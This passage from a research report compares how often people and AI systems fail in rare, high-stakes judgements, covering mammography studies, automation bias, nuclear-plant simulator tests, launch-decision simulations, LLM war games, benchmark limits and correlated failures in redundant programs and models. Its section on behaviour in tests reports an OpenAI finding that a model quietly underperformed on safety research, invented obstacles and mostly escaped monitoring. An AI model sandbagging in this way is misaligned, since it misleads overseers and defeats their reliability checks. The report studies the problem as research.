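If rarity changes only the threshold, the fairest comparison covers all thresholds. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen breast with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. In Taib and colleagues' study, that probability was 94 percent for the program and 88 percent for the readers. This difference is stronger evidence of the program's advantage than either error rate alone.

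A program with a fixed threshold applies the same standard for reporting cancer however rare cancer is. But enriching a test with cancer cases greatly inflates the share of the program's alarms that are correct. The error rates in Sossavi and colleagues' study imply that about 44 percent of the Hera-MI program's alarms were correct in the test, where about a fifth of the breasts had cancer. If 0.6 percent had cancer, as in ordinary screening, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct, for the same reason that nearly all of a missile detector's warnings are false.

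A program can also perform poorly for years without its users noticing. Sánchez describes an automated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the system before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge the overall error rate.

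### Experiments on automation bias

The best-known experiment on how radiologists respond to wrong advice is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten supplied ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was correct | Correct when the advice was wrong |
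|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The figures don't estimate error rates in real clinics, because the AI was fake, it gave wrong advice far more often than programs in clinical use do, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

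Two smaller studies also suggest that experience gives some protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI's false alarms reduced the rate at which inexperienced readers correctly identified normal scans from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and by 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers.

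A program can also mislead people by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Such a program can still help overall. Suppose it marks 88 of every 100 cancers, and people's detection of the other 12 falls by 32 percentage points. They then miss about four more of those 12 cancers. If the marks raise people's detection of the 88 by more than about four and a half points, they still find more cancers in total than they would without the program. An experiment with deliberately wrong advice measures only the harm, not the net effect that a study like MASAI measures.

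Sossavi and colleagues found that people sometimes trust a program too little. Four radiologists reviewed the marks of a first reader, which was either another radiologist or the Hera-MI program. In a random half of the cases, they knew who the first reader was. They were more likely to correct the program's errors than another radiologist's. Knowing who had read the scan first raised their correction rate from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

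But this scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct cancer marks from the program, while they dismissed none from their colleagues. The final decisions were right 80.8 percent of the time after the program's reading and 85.0 percent after a radiologist's. The difference arose mainly because the program raised so many false alarms that the second readers did not remove them all.

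The results may differ because the readers believed different things about the AI. Dratsch and colleagues had built up their readers' trust with ten correct answers from the AI, while Sossavi and colleagues had told theirs about the program's error rates and common mistakes. If this explanation is right, officers who have watched a warning program work perfectly for years may respond more like Dratsch's radiologists. But the studies also differ in other ways, and no experiment has isolated the effect of this difference.

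Training does not always prevent physicians from being misled by errors in AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received language model advice that had serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

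In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second human reader who sees the first one's opinion, as in MASAI's control group, is therefore not a fully independent check either.

Using AI for a long time may also make people perform worse without it. In a study in Poland, 19 endoscopists detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. Sánchez cautions that the patients or the season might explain the difference. If the effect is real, people who are meant to take over when an AI system fails become less reliable during the years when it works.

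### Language models and physicians

Screening involves a narrow question about an image. Deciding whether a missile launch is an attack is more like diagnosing a patient from an incomplete history. Researchers have given this kind of diagnostic task to large language models. Sánchez's main evidence is a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, released in 2023. Expert graders did not know which physicians had used it.

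Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why physicians gained so little from access to it. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so its score is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but a more accurate model would not necessarily change how physicians use its advice.

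These scores measure the average quality of reasoning and do not count dangerous errors separately. Rabanser and colleagues criticized average success rates for AI agents for the same reason. The trial was also too small to measure rare errors. It used only six cases, so even if GPT-4 had made no dangerous errors, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of such errors would have been 39 percent. The trial with planted errors tested advice that could have harmed patients, but Sánchez reports a loss of accuracy and gives no count of harmful decisions.

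To compare dangerous errors by people and models, researchers would have to define those errors before the test and give both the same large set of cases. They would also have to report dangerous errors and needless emergency treatments per thousand cases, along with the average score.

### Applying this evidence to events that do not repeat

The tendency to report rare things less readily appears in experts as well as novices, so it probably affects warning officers too, but nobody knows how much. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared 2 to 5 percent of the time. The closest data on much rarer targets come from a game in which players looked for 78 prohibited items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those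 that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, and a real attack is far rarer than any of them.

Other features of the job could strengthen or weaken the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Officers get much the same feedback, since every alarm turns out to be false. But earlier experiments found that people were more willing to report rare targets after short sessions with many targets and feedback on each. Exercises with simulated attacks may do the same for officers, and orders to react to any sign of an attack may override their reluctance.

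The most realistic way to measure the effect would be to hide test cases in people's normal work, as Evans and colleagues did. This is safe in a hospital because a radiologist who tries to report cancer in a test case immediately learns that it is not real. It could be dangerous in missile warning, where a simulated attack on the live display at NORAD caused the false alarm of November 1979. Researchers could instead randomly assign officers to work with or without AI in a separate simulator, but the officers would know that no real missiles were coming.

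The error rates in these studies do not carry over to catastrophic failures. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women, too few to rule out that AI support made them 18 percent more common. The precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the number of failures, so if a failure happened once in a million judgements, a trial would need about 175 million judgements to be equally precise. A screening programme can also introduce AI gradually and withdraw it if interval cancers increase, but after a mistaken nuclear launch it would be too late to correct the policy.

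Medical AI also learns from a large number of real examples. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers marked on the basis of biopsies. There is no comparable data on nuclear attacks. An attacker who knew which signs a warning system detects could also try to avoid producing them, whereas tumours do not change their appearance to evade screening.

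## Simulator tests of people and benchmark tests of AI models

Serious emergencies at nuclear power stations are too rare for engineers to measure operators' error rates by counting mistakes, as medical researchers do with missed cancers. Engineers instead estimate the rates with formulas or watch crews in simulators. AI researchers test models on sets of questions and in invented crises. Both kinds of test can cover emergencies that have never happened, but their results are hard to convert into error rates for real emergencies.

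### How engineers estimate human error

A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one attempt. Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H, a method for estimating this probability, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The method starts from 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as working out why an alarm has sounded, and 0.001 for an action, such as pressing a button. The analyst then multiplies the starting value by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and the quality of the displays.

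Suppose a well-trained operator has to diagnose a fault under high stress and with barely enough time. The method's 2005 manual gives a factor of 10 for the time, 2 for the stress and 0.5 for the good training:

0.01 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The operator should therefore fail about one time in ten. For a poorly trained operator, the training factor is 10 instead of 0.5, and the product is 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the manual applies a correction, where p is the starting value and M is the product of the factors:

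pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

With p = 0.01 and M = 200, the result is 0.67.

The inputs depend largely on the analyst's judgement. An analyst who thought the well-trained operator had enough time would use a factor of 1 and get 0.01 instead of 0.1. Classing the task as an action would also make the result ten times lower. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

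### Estimates compared with real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), an NRC report, describes a test of these methods at a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced four emergencies. Two involved a ruptured steam generator tube, and two involved a loss of the water supply that cools the reactor. One emergency of each type was straightforward, and the other included faulty instruments. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who scored them had not seen the predictions.

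The faulty instruments made a large difference. Every crew found and isolated the damaged steam generator when the radiation readings worked, according to the report's summary, but seven of the 14 crews did not when some of the readings failed. In the harder loss of water, two of the three water-level gauges were wrong, and seven of the ten crews in the analysis started emergency cooling too late. They had been watching the levels but were so absorbed in the written procedure that they did not question the readings. The officers who recognized NORAD's false alarms had an advantage over these crews because they could check the warning against separate sensor data.

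Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the analysts' estimates differed by about a factor of ten for the loss of water and a factor of 100 for the tube rupture. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. The table shows some estimates from a Mexican team that used a method called ASEP.

| Task | Estimated chance of failure | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with a leaking relief valve | 2.5% | All |
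| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly, with some readings missing | 2.5% | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly, with all readings available | 0.4% | 1 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before core damage, after starting too late to meet the first deadline | 31% | 0 of 7 |

The crews in the tube rupture had to keep interpreting the state of the reactor while they followed a written procedure. The team underestimated their failures mainly because it assumed that crews following a procedure had nothing left to diagnose.

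The last row covers the seven crews that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling, all of which later recovered. Most teams of analysts were too pessimistic about them, because standard practice treats a crew that has failed once as more likely to fail again. The NRC suggests that new information can offset this effect. The evidence is weak because there were only seven crews. Even if the true failure rate had been 31 percent, there would have been about a 7 percent chance of all seven recovering.

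Two of the teams used SPAR-H but applied it differently. The NRC's team classed most tasks as actions, while Idaho National Laboratory's team included a diagnosis in every task in the loss-of-water scenarios. The NRC's team also treated misleading gauges as a form of complexity, for which the largest factor is 5, while the Idaho team treated them as a fault in the displays, for which the factor can be 50. Together, these differences could move an estimate from 0.5 percent (0.001 × 5) to 50 percent (0.01 × 50).

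The simulator tests could show when error estimates for difficult tasks were far too low, but they could not confirm low error rates for easy tasks. When none of the 14 crews failed, the NRC's 90 percent range for the failure rate ran from one in 10,000 to 13 percent, which is wide enough to fit almost any estimate.

One team had better data because its members included a former trainer, who recalled roughly how many crews had made a given mistake in about 1,000 training sessions. The NRC found that these recollections matched the crews' performance very closely. Armed forces could keep written counts of the mistakes their warning officers make in exercises.

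In a later study, several teams applied each method, which helped to separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that four crews attempted four tasks in an American plant's simulator. All four crews failed the hardest task and three failed the next hardest, but none failed the other two. Nine teams of analysts made predictions after visiting the plant and interviewing its trainers.

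Teams using the same method mostly produced estimates within a factor of ten of one another, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Liao and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have benefited from the visit, their familiarity with American crews, and the lessons of the Halden study. Many analysts still underestimated how often crews failed the hardest task. The analysts also disagreed considerably about the easiest task, apparently because they had no agreed error rate for people working in good conditions.

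These results limit what we can conclude by comparing an AI system with an estimated human error probability. If a program errs one time in 300 and the SPAR-H estimate for an officer is one in 100, the threefold difference is smaller than the typical disagreement between analysts. The comparison would be more convincing if officers and the program had worked through the same simulated cases.

### People facing a simulated missile warning

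The best-known simulation of a nuclear warning is The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries the American president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, designed the virtual-reality simulation. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

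The Guardian journalist Julian Borger described the simulation, in which the participant plays the president, in *15 minutes to save the world* (2021). A siren sounds, and a military aide leads the way to an underground room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably heading for America's missile silos. A general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before a clock runs out. Borger had less than 13 minutes left at that point.

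The aide then set out three possible attacks on Russia. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million people and the largest 30 to 45 million. When Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, the aides could not rule it out. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike only if the missiles landed and proved real. This resembles the rule that Podvig believes the Soviet leadership followed in 1983.

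In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when warned of a possible false alarm. But Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that "only very few decided not to respond", which is hard to reconcile with a third of participants not launching. Some of that third may have postponed an attack, as Borger did, and Kütt was speaking before the results were final. Neither account includes the number of participants, so the margin of error for the two-thirds figure can't be calculated. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) have deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews in a data archive, so other researchers should be able to check the figure.

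If real leaders behaved this way, the last human link before a launch would be much less reliable than people might hope. In the invented chain at the start, raising the leader's chance of ordering a launch from one in 20 to two in three would make the chain fail once in 75 years instead of once in 1,000.

The two-thirds figure is not an error rate, because the simulation ends when the aide displays the launch codes and deliberately leaves open what happens next, so nobody can score a launch as right or wrong. To measure errors, researchers could randomly give some participants a real attack and others a false alarm, with realistic differences in the evidence, and count needless launches and failures to recognize an attack. If the two groups launched equally often, participants would have shown no ability to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

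The choice also depends on how the options are presented. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes a separate survey experiment by Weiner, in which more people decided against a launch when the list explicitly included that option. Most of the people who changed their answer would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues found that a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians became more attractive when the survey listed it next to one that would kill two million, even to some people who would otherwise have chosen not to strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports similar survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans.

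A different list of options could have produced a different launch rate from the same participants. A real president's choice probably also depends on the options the military presents. Students and policy professionals are imperfect substitutes for presidents, but presidents may not be much better prepared. Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision.

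### Language models in war games

Researchers have also put language models in the position of national leaders. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They then had OpenAI models, including GPT-4, generate the decisions of similar teams. The models' decisions broadly matched the experts' but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

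The models' choices also changed depending on whether they decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are now obsolete, so the findings are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because the experts and the models faced the same scenario.

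Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an action and separately chose the one it would take, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

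At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit, but escalated much further in games with a deadline.

The gap between Payne's 95 percent and the two-thirds of people who launched in The Nuclear Biscuit does not show that models are more dangerous. Payne's models had many turns on which to use a weapon, while Weiner and Kütt's participants made one decision. A player with only a 10 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 79 percent of 15-turn games. Payne's models were also fighting over territory and prestige, while the participants were responding to a report of incoming missiles. The 21 games also involved just three models, so they are weaker evidence about AI in general than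 21 games between different players would be.

Neither war game tested whether a model can recognize a false warning. A model could do well at that task and still escalate recklessly in the role of a national leader, or the reverse. The results are relevant to proposals to let AI advise leaders in a crisis, but they provide little evidence about AI's error rate at a warning centre.

### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate

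AI developers usually report the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, shows how much this score can overstate a model's reliability. Its 544 questions are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

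The size of the drop indicates how the errors are spread across questions. A model that always failed on the same 3 percent of questions would score 97 percent on both measures. A model with a 3 percent chance of failing on each try at every question would get all five tries right only 86 percent of the time. The best models' errors are therefore spread over many more questions than they get wrong in a single try.

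People are inconsistent too. At Halden, crews from the same plant, with the same training and procedures, handled identical emergencies differently. A fair comparison would therefore test people on the same repetitions and variants as the models, rather than assume they would score 100 percent because the questions are easy.

Even a perfect and consistent score would leave a lot of uncertainty. By the rule of three, 544 questions without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.55 percent, so a model that assessed one suspected launch a day could still make two mistakes a year. That limit would also apply only to similar questions. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, which is a good way to find weaknesses but does not produce a representative sample of the cases in any real job.

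A score also does not show whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by comparing a model's stated confidence with its results. A model that states 80 percent confidence on a group of tasks should succeed on about 80 percent of them. A model with this ability could refer warnings it is unsure about to an officer and handle the rest.

However, a model that is well calibrated in a test can be poorly calibrated in use if the base rate changes. Suppose that half the cases in a test are attacks, and that the model is right 99 percent of the time when it reports an attack with 99 percent confidence. On a day when the chance of a real attack is one in a million, the same evidence would mean about a one in 10,000 chance. A model that passed the test but still reported 99 percent would be badly misleading.

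Severity is also difficult to score. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of a safety rule at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. This may be reasonable for an agent that handles customer accounts, but not for a warning system, where some errors waste an officer's time and others could start a war.

### Behaviour in tests and in real use

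OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes errors that depended on how a task was framed, whereas calculations of reliability usually treat errors as random. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as research on AI capabilities and 10 percent when it was framed as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

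The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also have been easy to count. The model instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect it.

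This is a serious problem for estimating failure rates from tests. If a model performs worse on work it objects to, thousands of successes on other work are little evidence of how it will do on that work. A model might well object to nuclear warning work, since a correct report of an attack could lead to millions of deaths. If it held back without saying so, it might pass every routine test and then miss a real attack. This is only a possibility, since OpenAI did not test it and its coding tasks were very different.

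People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed far fewer of the added cancers when they knew it was an experiment. But a drill can make people more careless. Weiner told Borger that some participants in The Nuclear Biscuit may have picked an option just to get the experience over with. A real president might do the same under pressure, or might think much harder because the deaths would be real. An officer might hesitate to report a real attack for moral reasons that never arise in an exercise.

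In one respect, this problem is easier to solve for AI. Engineers can run a model alongside a live warning system, insert simulated attacks into its copy of the data, and keep its output from anyone who could act on it. If the simulated data are realistic enough, the model will be unable to tell them from data on a real attack. Doing the same to officers on duty would risk repeating the false alarm of November 1979. But engineers would have to repeat the test for every new model, because a problem absent from one version can appear in a later one, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

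## How often people and machines fail on the same cases

The tests described so far measure each person's or model's error rate separately. But a person or model that checks another's work can have a very low error rate and still add no safety if it fails on exactly the cases that the first one gets wrong.

### How much a second link adds

Suppose that link A fails on a share a of all cases and link B on a share b. The share on which both fail is

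P(both fail) = a × b + c

where c is the covariance of their failures. The covariance is zero if the links fail independently, positive if they tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. The chance that both fail also equals a multiplied by B's failure rate on the cases where A fails.

Suppose a person and an AI system check the same cases, and each fails on one case in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one case in 10,000. If the AI system instead fails on half of the cases that the person gets wrong, both fail on one in 200. The system then catches only half of the person's errors, although it is right 99 percent of the time overall.

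A Korean study provides real data for this calculation. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the mammograms of 454 women who had survived cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. It compared a commercial program's results on the stored images with the radiologists' original reports.

| | AI found | AI missed | Total |
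|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologists missed | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

If the misses had been independent, the program and the radiologists would both have missed about 85 cancers (183 × 211 / 454). They missed 145 of the same cancers, 1.7 times as many. The program missed 40 percent of all the cancers but 69 percent of those that the radiologists missed, so it was a much worse backup for them than its overall miss rate suggests.

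Some of these cancers do not show up on a mammogram, so neither the radiologists nor the program could have found them there. Doctors used other means, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, to find the 211 that the radiologists had missed. If 133 cancers were invisible on the mammograms, this alone would explain the overlap. Of the other 321, the program would have missed 50 and the radiologists 78. If those misses were independent, both would have missed about 12 of the same cancers, which is the number of joint misses left after subtracting the 133.

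Cancers that don't show up on the images are still joint failures, but catching them would take another kind of scan, not another reader of the same images. The Americans used a similar check when they compared satellite data with radar data.

The figure of 1.7 may not apply elsewhere. The radiologists had ultrasound results when they wrote their reports, and most of the women had dense breasts, which make cancers harder to see. Jung and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary screening in which the program and the radiologists both missed only 8 percent of cancers, compared with 32 percent in their own study.

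False alarms overlapped much less. The program raised 28 among 454 women without cancer, and radiologists had judged 25 of those 28 mammograms to be clear. A hospital that recalled women only when both the program and the radiologists suspected cancer would have avoided most of the program's false alarms but missed 249 of the 454 cancers. Recalling women when either suspected cancer would have missed 145. Two links that rarely raise the same false alarms can therefore still miss many of the same cases.

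### What multiplying two miss rates assumes

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to judging an AI system by its accuracy alone. The developers of a laboratory safety test had concluded that current models were unsafe to use because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour is right not to reject a system for its error rate alone, since even a mediocre one makes a laboratory safer if it notices hazards that people overlook.

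Radpour calculates that if a person misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30 percent, only 6 percent will be missed by both. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the AI is as likely to miss a hazard the person overlooked as one the person noticed. Radpour's reason for assuming this is that AI does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That supports the assumption for lapses of attention, but not for hazards that are hard to recognize even for someone paying attention. Radpour did not measure how often people and AI miss the same hazards.

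If we know only the two miss rates, the share of hazards that both people and the AI miss could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent. If the AI missed 69 percent of the hazards that people missed, as the program did with the Korean cancers, the share would be 14 percent. Radpour acknowledges that errors are most dangerous when they are correlated, and recommends that benchmarks measure the correlation.

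Measuring how often the second link misses the first link's failures takes many cases, because only those the first link gets wrong count. If a program fails on 20 of 2,000 simulated warnings and an officer judges all 20 correctly, the officer's failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 14 percent, by the exact version of the rule of three. Testers can save the officer's time by using mainly cases that the program gets wrong, as long as they mix in enough others that the officer can't guess the answer.

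### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers have long faced the same problem with backup equipment. Two pumps in a power station may fail together because they share a power supply, stand in the same flooded basement, or had the same careless mechanic. A common way to allow for this is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting every copy. If each of two pumps fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

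βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands (p) and 10 percent of those failures come from a shared cause (β), both pumps fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Without shared causes, they would fail together once in a million. Adding a third pump would barely help, because this simple model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. A separate power supply might help much more.

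When exact copies of a program receive the same input, a software fault that makes one copy fail will almost always make the others fail too, so β is close to 1 for these faults. One fault can therefore affect a whole fleet of driverless cars. For the same reason, running a warning program on three computers protects against broken hardware but not against a bad rule in the program.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence task

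An obvious remedy is to have different people write the programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. The researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would process radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence system. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers accepted it.

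Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million cases. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of those cases.

The counts also show that a second program would have helped a lot. A single program failed on average once in 1,400 cases, while a randomly chosen pair failed together once in 77,000. If failures had been independent, though, a pair would have failed together only once in about 2.7 million cases.

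About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in pure mathematics but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded its numbers. Others wrote a check for whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the students had not copied from their neighbours. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

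Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper had conceded that its result came from one small task and might not extend to others. It rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently, but did not reject using several programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that subjective arguments cannot justify assuming independence where testing cannot show it.

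### Why hard cases make independent designers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why this happens even when programmers never communicate. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a particular case. For an easy case θ is near zero, and for a hard one it may be large. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, this gives

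P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average failure rate of a single program. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so independent work leads to independent failures only under that unlikely condition.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but they land tails together 26 percent of the time instead of 25.

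The effect is much larger when failures are concentrated in a few hard cases. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no more than a tenth of programs fail on any one case. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because they tend to fail on the same cases, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

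Voting can make failure more likely. On a case that 60 percent of programmers get wrong, a single program has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, but a majority vote of 21 programs has about an 83 percent chance. Adding more programs to the vote helps only on cases that most programmers get right.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own set of hard cases, so the covariance c in the first formula becomes the covariance between a case's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other. If the same cases are hard for both, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. If the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other, c is negative and the programs fail together less often than independence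 predicts. Littlewood and Miller show that a negative c is possible in theory, and that making different decisions during development tends to produce programs that behave differently.

The difference matters only if it changes which cases are hard. A different method for testing whether points line up might have prevented the mistake about three points on a line, but writing the program in another language would not have.

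Pairing a person with a machine is an unusually strong form of deliberate diversity. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi applied this idea to mammography in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). But a radiologist and a program that look at the same image are both limited by what it shows.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Engineers are again experimenting with many versions of the same program because language models have made programs cheap to write, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A related idea is to have several AI models judge the same case and to trust their verdict if they agree.

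Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a data set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another data set, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

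These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The difference matters when models judge whether a warning is real or false, because two wrong models always agree when only one wrong answer is possible.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions. Across 130 models, similarity beyond the level expected from accuracy rose with capability. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

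Newer models also share many of their errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors were independent, only two or three would be expected to overlap. Checking one model's answers with the other would have caught fewer than a quarter of its errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three independent judges that accurate would be right about 98 percent of the time, but the majority vote of these three was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely better than one model alone.

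Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap, since good models would all be marked wrong on the same questions. If 3 percent of the official answers are wrong and two models err independently on 5 percent of questions, each model would be marked wrong on nearly 8 percent of questions, and both on about 3 percent. That shared rate is about five times what it would be if the two models were marked wrong independently. Researchers should therefore recheck the questions that every good model is marked wrong on before relying on such a test.

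Combining less similar models reduces the overlap in their errors but may lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small, openly available ones. In one set of comparisons, adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent information and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90 to 91.5 percent. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still did better without the others. In a second set, on safety, the mixed group did best.

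Repeating a question to the same model is a weaker remedy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated quantities, each model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around its typical error on that question. Averaging the answers removes this variation but not the typical error. The typical errors were also strongly correlated across models.

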